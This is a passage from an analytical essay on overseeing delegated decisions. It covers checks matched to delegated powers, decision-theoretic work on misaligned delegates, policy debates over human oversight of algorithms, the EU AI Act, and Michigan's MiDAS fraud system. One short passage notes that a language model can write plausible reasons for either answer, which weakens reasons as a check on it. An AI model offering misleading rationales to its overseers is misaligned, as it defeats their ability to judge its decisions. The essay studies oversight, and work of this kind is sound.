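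Susienka disagrees with Millar and Kerr less than it seems. Millar and Kerr are most concerned with emergencies, while Susienka sets aside decisions that people must make in seconds. An unconscious patient probably needs the right drug more than they need a doctor who feels responsible for choosing it. The disagreement is sharper over slow decisions, such as whether to stop treating a cancer. A machine could estimate the patient's chances and leave the decision to the patient and doctor, but the doctor would have to do more than nominally approve the estimate.

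Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option, and would let the public debate which decisions should carry a right to a human decision-maker. She would also let people choose an AI judge, perhaps because human judges had treated them unfairly. That makes sense if the right exists for the defendant's benefit, since the defendant can then waive it. But it does less to address the worry that judges would lose practice at judging, which would happen even if defendants chose AI willingly.

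## Matching oversight to the kind of delegation

Anyone responsible for a delegated decision needs a way to catch mistakes. Checking every case by hand would defeat much of the purpose of delegating, so it helps to know which power, if any, the delegate holds.

### The cost of a wrong label

Suppose a bank treats its credit model as a calculator. Staff check that the program runs properly but don't review its answers. But the model determines which applicants the bank refuses, and it can do this badly even when its arithmetic is correct. If it gives low scores to people who have recently moved house, although they repay as reliably as anyone else, the bank will keep refusing them. The bank will probably never discover the mistake, because it has no repayment records for people it turned away.

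The opposite mistake wastes effort. Suppose a payroll program docks 15 minutes' pay from anyone who clocks in seven minutes late, which the contract does not allow. A manager who regards the program as a delegate might read 500 payslips a month and keep finding the same fault. She could have found it in a minute by entering a made-up employee who arrived seven minutes late. If the rule is correct, she finds nothing in the 500 payslips and probably learns to stop paying attention.

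Testing the payroll program only requires confirming that the rule is right and that the program follows it. To test the credit model, the bank has to find out whether its answers are good, perhaps by lending small sums to some people with low scores and seeing whether they repay.

### Checks for each power

The table pairs each power with a mistake that is easy to overlook and a check that would reveal it or limit the damage.

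| Power | Mistake that is easy to overlook | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An alert when nothing is there | Blind tests that include many empty searches |
| Clearance by silence | A missed target | A second look at a random sample of unflagged cases |
| Veto | A needless refusal | An appeal to someone who can lift the refusal |
| Recommendation | Bad advice that people adopt without thinking | A log of overrides and how those cases turned out |
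| Default | An outcome that nobody knew they could stop | Proof that the notice arrived, and a way to undo the result |
| Final choice | A run of bad decisions before anyone notices | Limits of scope, and a quick way to withdraw the power |
| Choice of the rule | The same fault in every case | A trial on past cases before anyone applies the rule |

Blind tests need many empty searches, because a dog that gives a false alert in 10% of them has a 59% chance of completing five without a mistake, but only about a 4% chance of completing 30. The assessor should not know the answers either, since dog teams failed far more often under double-blind conditions.

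Checking a fairly small sample can reveal a lot about clearance by silence. If an employer rereads 300 randomly chosen applications that its software rejected and finds no mistakes, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the rejections were mistaken. That may be good enough for job applications but not for landmines, so a demining team that treats ground as clear because a rat gave no signal should search all of it again by some other means.

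Appeals work well against a veto because the person it harms usually knows about it. If a bank's software blocks a card payment, the customer finds out at the till and can phone to have the block lifted. The bank should record how often staff lift blocks. If they lift nearly every one, the software should probably lose its veto and only make recommendations.

When a delegate only recommends, a log of how often people override its recommendations can show whether they are still making the decisions themselves. The number of overrides is hard to interpret alone, so the log should also record what happened after each decision. When a delegate acts unless someone objects, the most important question is whether the person who could object knew about the plan in time. A coding agent that plans to delete a file in ten minutes unless the user objects could move it to a recycling folder instead, so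 that a user who was at lunch can get it back.

When a delegate makes the final choice, limits should cover the total as well as each case. A shop that lets a model approve refunds of up to $100 could still lose $1 million in a night if someone found a way to obtain 10,000 of them. A daily cap would stop the refunds until a person had looked at them. When nobody can take back control in time, as with the pigeons Skinner trained to guide a falling missile, people can rely only on the limits they set beforehand.

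### When to delegate at all

These checks reduce the harm a bad delegate can do, but the giver still has to decide whether to delegate. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) models this choice as one in which the giver weighs the delegate's accuracy, how closely its values match her own, and its reach, meaning the range of decisions and options available to it.

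In one of their examples, Alice must decide whether to open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 points, each equally likely. If she leaves it shut, she gets nothing. Opening it earns her 2 points on average, so on her own she always opens it. Unlike her, Bob learns one number that is not in the box. If he wanted exactly what she wants, delegating to him would earn her 2.33 points on average.

But Bob's own payoff is Alice's plus 4 or Alice's minus 3, with equal probability. He therefore opens some boxes she would want shut and leaves shut others she would want open. This reduces her average to 1.92, slightly less than she gets by deciding for herself. His different aims lower her average by more than the third of a point that his extra knowledge adds.

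In another example, Bob has the same aims and knowledge as Alice but greater reach, meaning he can get at more boxes. Alice will face one of three boxes, which are worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average if she opens them. She would leave the last one shut, so if each box is equally likely, she expects 0.67 points. Bob will face one of those three or two others, worth 2.5 and 5. If each of the five is equally likely, he would earn her 1.90 points on average, so she would gain by delegating even if he kept one point as his fee. Greater reach can also make delegation worse, because some of the extra options may be terrible.

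Delegating every possible decision is much harder to justify. Even if Bob shares her values, Alice must "totally trust" him. This means that whenever she learns that he expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she expects it too:

E_Alice[X | E_Bob(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t.

If the delegate's values may differ from the giver's, he must also rank every pair of options as she would if she knew his beliefs and values. Few people could meet this condition for one another, let alone for a machine. But Herrmann and colleagues find that delegating a limited range of decisions can be rational even when the delegate's values differ considerably from the giver's, which is a good argument for limiting the scope of delegation.

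The main difficulty in applying the model is that Alice knows the odds in every box and how Bob's aims might differ from hers, while a hospital rarely knows the equivalent about a program. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a giver could learn by delegating repeatedly and watching the results, but they accept that this works less well as the stakes rise. The model also includes only the giver's payoffs. If Bob's choices harmed a third person but not Alice, delegating to him could be rational for her and still be wrong.

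### The best machine and the best delegate

Even when delegating makes sense, the most accurate machine may not be the best delegate. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies a person who hands over some cases without reviewing the answers and keeps the rest. In the paper's example, if users never let a flight-booking assistant book business trips, its designer can stop optimising it for those and make it better at booking holidays.

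A numerical example shows how much this can matter. The right answer to each case is a number, and the loss is the squared distance from it. The person can tell the four types of case apart. The machine cannot, but it has other information that she lacks. In one type the right answer is always 40, so she never needs help with it. A machine designed for all four types has to allow for those 40s, which makes its answers too high in many of the other cases. Greenwood and colleagues compare this machine with one designed only for the three types she finds difficult.

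| Machine designed for | Average loss if it decides everything | Average loss if the person keeps the easy type |
|---|---|---|
| All four types | 202 | 54.5 |
| The three difficult types | 268 | 5.3 |

The person working alone would have an average loss of 204. The specialised machine does worse than that alone, but when she works with it, their loss is about a tenth of what it would be with the general machine. An overseer who tested both machines on every type of case would choose the wrong one.

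The specialised machine also needs a firmer limit on its scope. If she carelessly began handing over the easy type too, its average loss on those cases would be about 1,049, compared with 590 for the general machine. The model assumes she knows which cases the machine handles better than she does. Greenwood and colleagues suggest that people could learn this from experience, but that would be difficult if nobody told them how the cases they handed over turned out.

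### From overseeing decisions to approving systems

Governments have mostly tried to make algorithms safe by having people oversee them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) collects 41 policy documents that call for this, including laws, draft laws and official guidance. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Others go further, such as Canada's requirement that a person make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system.

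Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, they rarely cite evidence that human oversight works, and the vast majority of the research Green reviews suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies require. The more recent experiments with approval requests, described in an earlier section, mostly support this. The second flaw follows from the first, because a reviewer who cannot catch the errors still makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and gives the agency and its suppliers someone junior to blame.

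Green would move the main check from the individual decision to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the task. If the agency planned to rely on human reviewers, it would have to produce evidence that they improve the results. The agency would then publish this justification, and the public would have to review and approve it before the agency could use the algorithm.

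Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, suggest starting instead with whether the algorithm does better than the people now doing the job. Human officials can be very inconsistent. The results of American disability claims, for example, differ markedly between officials. Coglianese and Lai also cite an estimate that using algorithms in bail decisions could cut jailing by up to 42% with no increase in crime. If a better algorithm had to wait two years for approval under Green's scheme, people would spend those years under a worse system that nobody had ever had to justify.

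*The Automated State* (Engstrom, 2024) adds that heavy procedures can paralyse a government that is already too cautious, and that well-funded groups are best placed to exploit them. The scope of the rules is also hard to define, because a narrow definition of AI leaves out crude programs that do great harm, and a broad one covers nearly everything a modern government does.

These are strong objections to a slow approval process, but they don't undermine Green's demand for evidence, because an agency can't know that an algorithm beats its staff without measuring both. A reasonable compromise might be to require full public approval only for systems that can choose the rule or make final decisions about important benefits or penalties, and a published test for the rest.

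### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures have long delegated to agencies that know more than they do and may not share their aims. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on American administrative law to address a similar problem that arises when people use AI systems to help regulate AI. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. The agency must give its true reasons, not ones it thought up afterwards, and must normally invite public comment before making a rule.

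Courts can enforce many of these requirements without being experts. A judge who can't tell whether a limit on a chemical is correct can still see whether the agency considered the evidence and answered its critics. Caputo applies this idea to an AI company that must decide how capable a new model can be before it needs a full safety evaluation. An AI could research and propose the threshold under clear instructions, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject it. Caputo thinks people may want to keep the most serious questions, such as the use of autonomous AI in the military, under much closer human control.

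These limits may be weaker than they sound. Coglianese and Lai note that the Supreme Court has accepted a goal as vague as "public interest, convenience, and necessity" as an intelligible principle. They argue that a machine-learning system would easily meet this standard, because its designers have to state its objective with mathematical precision. But a precise objective can still be the wrong one, and people now give many AI systems their goals in ordinary, often vague, language.

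Reasons are also a weaker check on a language model than on an official, because a model can write plausible ones for either answer. Officials can write misleading reasons too, but a court can ask for the documents they had at the time. Caputo hopes researchers will learn to inspect a model's internal workings and monitor its written reasoning, which could eventually reveal more about its reasons than anyone can learn about an official's. Until they can do this reliably, it is safer to judge an AI by its test results than by its explanations.

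### Handlers for machines

Administrative law offers procedures for people who do not know the delegate well. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* takes almost the opposite approach. It proposes that people who supervise opaque AI systems, especially in war, get to know them as a handler gets to know a dog. The handlers would join while developers were still training the system, see its early mistakes, and try to trick or break it. Later they would decide whether it was safe for a particular mission, stop it if necessary, help repair it, and answer for what it did.

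This has clear advantages over giving an untrained person a finished system and an approval button. Someone who has watched a targeting system confuse tractors with tanks in the snow knows when to distrust it. She doesn't need to understand its code, just as a dog handler doesn't need to understand how a dog's nose works.

The paper concedes that dogs and machines differ in several ways. A dog's mistake usually affects one place, but a fault in networked software could spread to many weapons. Handlers may also become too attached to machines that are supposed to be expendable, as when one soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot. The paper suggests that a handler could work with the same AI program in successive robots, and so keep the same partner when a robot is lost.

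A more serious objection is that the proposal relies heavily on a handler's "gut feelings", though Lit's experiment with dogs in the church suggests that a handler's beliefs can also produce false alerts. Familiarity doesn't show which feelings to trust, so handlers of machines would need blind tests too. Their knowledge could also go out of date overnight if a developer updated the system. A handler may notice that one dog is tired, but nobody can develop a feel for thousands of benefit claims that a program settles while the office is closed.

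### The European duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act gives oversight duties to both the developers of high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and stay aware of automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

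When a system identifies someone from their face or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police and border work if the requirement would be disproportionate. Angela Lipps's case suggests that the second check should rely on evidence other than the photographs.

These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and public benefits, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports the new dates.

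Article 14 is better than simply requiring a human in the loop, because it specifies what the overseer must be able to do. But it doesn't itself require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch, which is the evidence Green wants. The Act also has the gap Engstrom describes, because its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Article 14 therefore probably wouldn't cover a program like the one in Michigan that wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud.

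### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the system as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS compared what employers and claimants had reported. If it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, which she had to answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post.

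MiDAS then applied "logic trees", the agency's fixed rules. If the claimant did not reply in time, it found that she had deliberately misled the agency. It also found fraud if she chose certain answers, even if she said she had not meant to give false information. She then had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS demanded the money plus a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. If she did not pay, the state could take her tax refund and part of her wages.

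Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. Her former employer said she had left voluntarily, which would have made her ineligible, and in May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case. MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account, but Cahoo, who was no longer claiming benefits, said she never saw it. A year later MiDAS found that she had committed fraud, and the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. She admitted under oath that she had deleted some of the agency's emails and ignored its letters, but neither is evidence that she had lied to get benefits.

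An early review of some of the cases found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed all 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency had reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
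|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Altogether, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. MiDAS had no way to determine intent, and in most of the reversed cases the agency concluded that people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

MiDAS was a tool, like the Robodebt software, even though the agency seemed to have delegated the final choice to it. A hundred clerks with the same logic trees would have accused the same people. The important delegation came earlier, when the state gave the agency the power to decide whether each claimant had committed fraud. That power went to the officials who wrote and approved the logic trees. They could choose the rule, and they used it to decide what thousands of strangers had intended. For the claimants, the rule worked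 as a default, because an accusation became a debt unless they objected in time.

This affects which remedy would have worked. The US Department of Labor told the agency in September 2015 that a fraud determination "may not be made by an automated system", according to a later opinion in the same case from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. But staff who made these determinations by hand used the same logic trees, and the agency reversed 44% of the findings in cases that went to an investigator. That rate was much lower than 85%, possibly in part because investigators received different kinds of cases, but it was still very high for a process that involved people.

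The investigators' cases also shared a fault in how the agency calculated earnings. By May 2017 it had reversed 6,872 findings in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of these, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), it had spread a person's wages evenly over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt did. An examiner who checked the arithmetic would not have noticed the problem.

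MiDAS most needed a trial of its rule on past cases. Before using the logic trees, the agency could have run them on old claims, telephoned the people they identified as fraudsters, and listened to their explanations. If 85% of the findings were wrong, the chance that five chosen at random would all be right is less than one in 10,000, so officials could have discovered the fault in an afternoon.

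Because the agency treated silence as guilt, it also needed proof that its questionnaires had arrived. It should have explained what each person was accused of and what would happen if she didn't answer. CSG, a consulting company, had advised it to include the details of the accusation and make clear that a reply was required, but the new form did neither. The agency also kept writing to another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, at an address where she no longer lived, even though the post office had returned several letters.

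CSG had also recommended that an examiner review each decision. This might have helped, but under its plan examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with MiDAS, so agreeing would have been easier than thinking the case through. It would have been better to let examiners depart from the logic trees freely and to log the results, so that managers could spot possible problems with rules that examiners often departed from.

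People could appeal through several levels of review. In 2023, a federal appeals court relied partly on this appeals process in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* when it ruled that Cahoo and three other claimants could not sue two of the agency's supervisors. But most of the people harmed never appealed. Only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, were appealed. Engstrom notes that individual appeals do little to correct faults that run through a whole system.

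Finally, the agency had set no threshold for withdrawing the power. One official, Stephen Geskey, testified that he had advised against the logic trees and that his advice "went unheeded". The agency stopped the automatic findings only in August 2015, after staff warned the director that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. It could have decided at the start to suspend all collection if, say, more than 10% of the findings in a monthly random sample proved wrong.

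*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that in January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of the people MiDAS had accused. By then, some had lost their homes or gone bankrupt. Engstrom complains that critics keep returning to this decade-old disaster, and it may well be an unusually bad case. Michigan has since banned fraud findings that rest solely on a computer-identified discrepancy. However, an examiner who treated silence as proof of intent could still make many of the same mistakes by hand.
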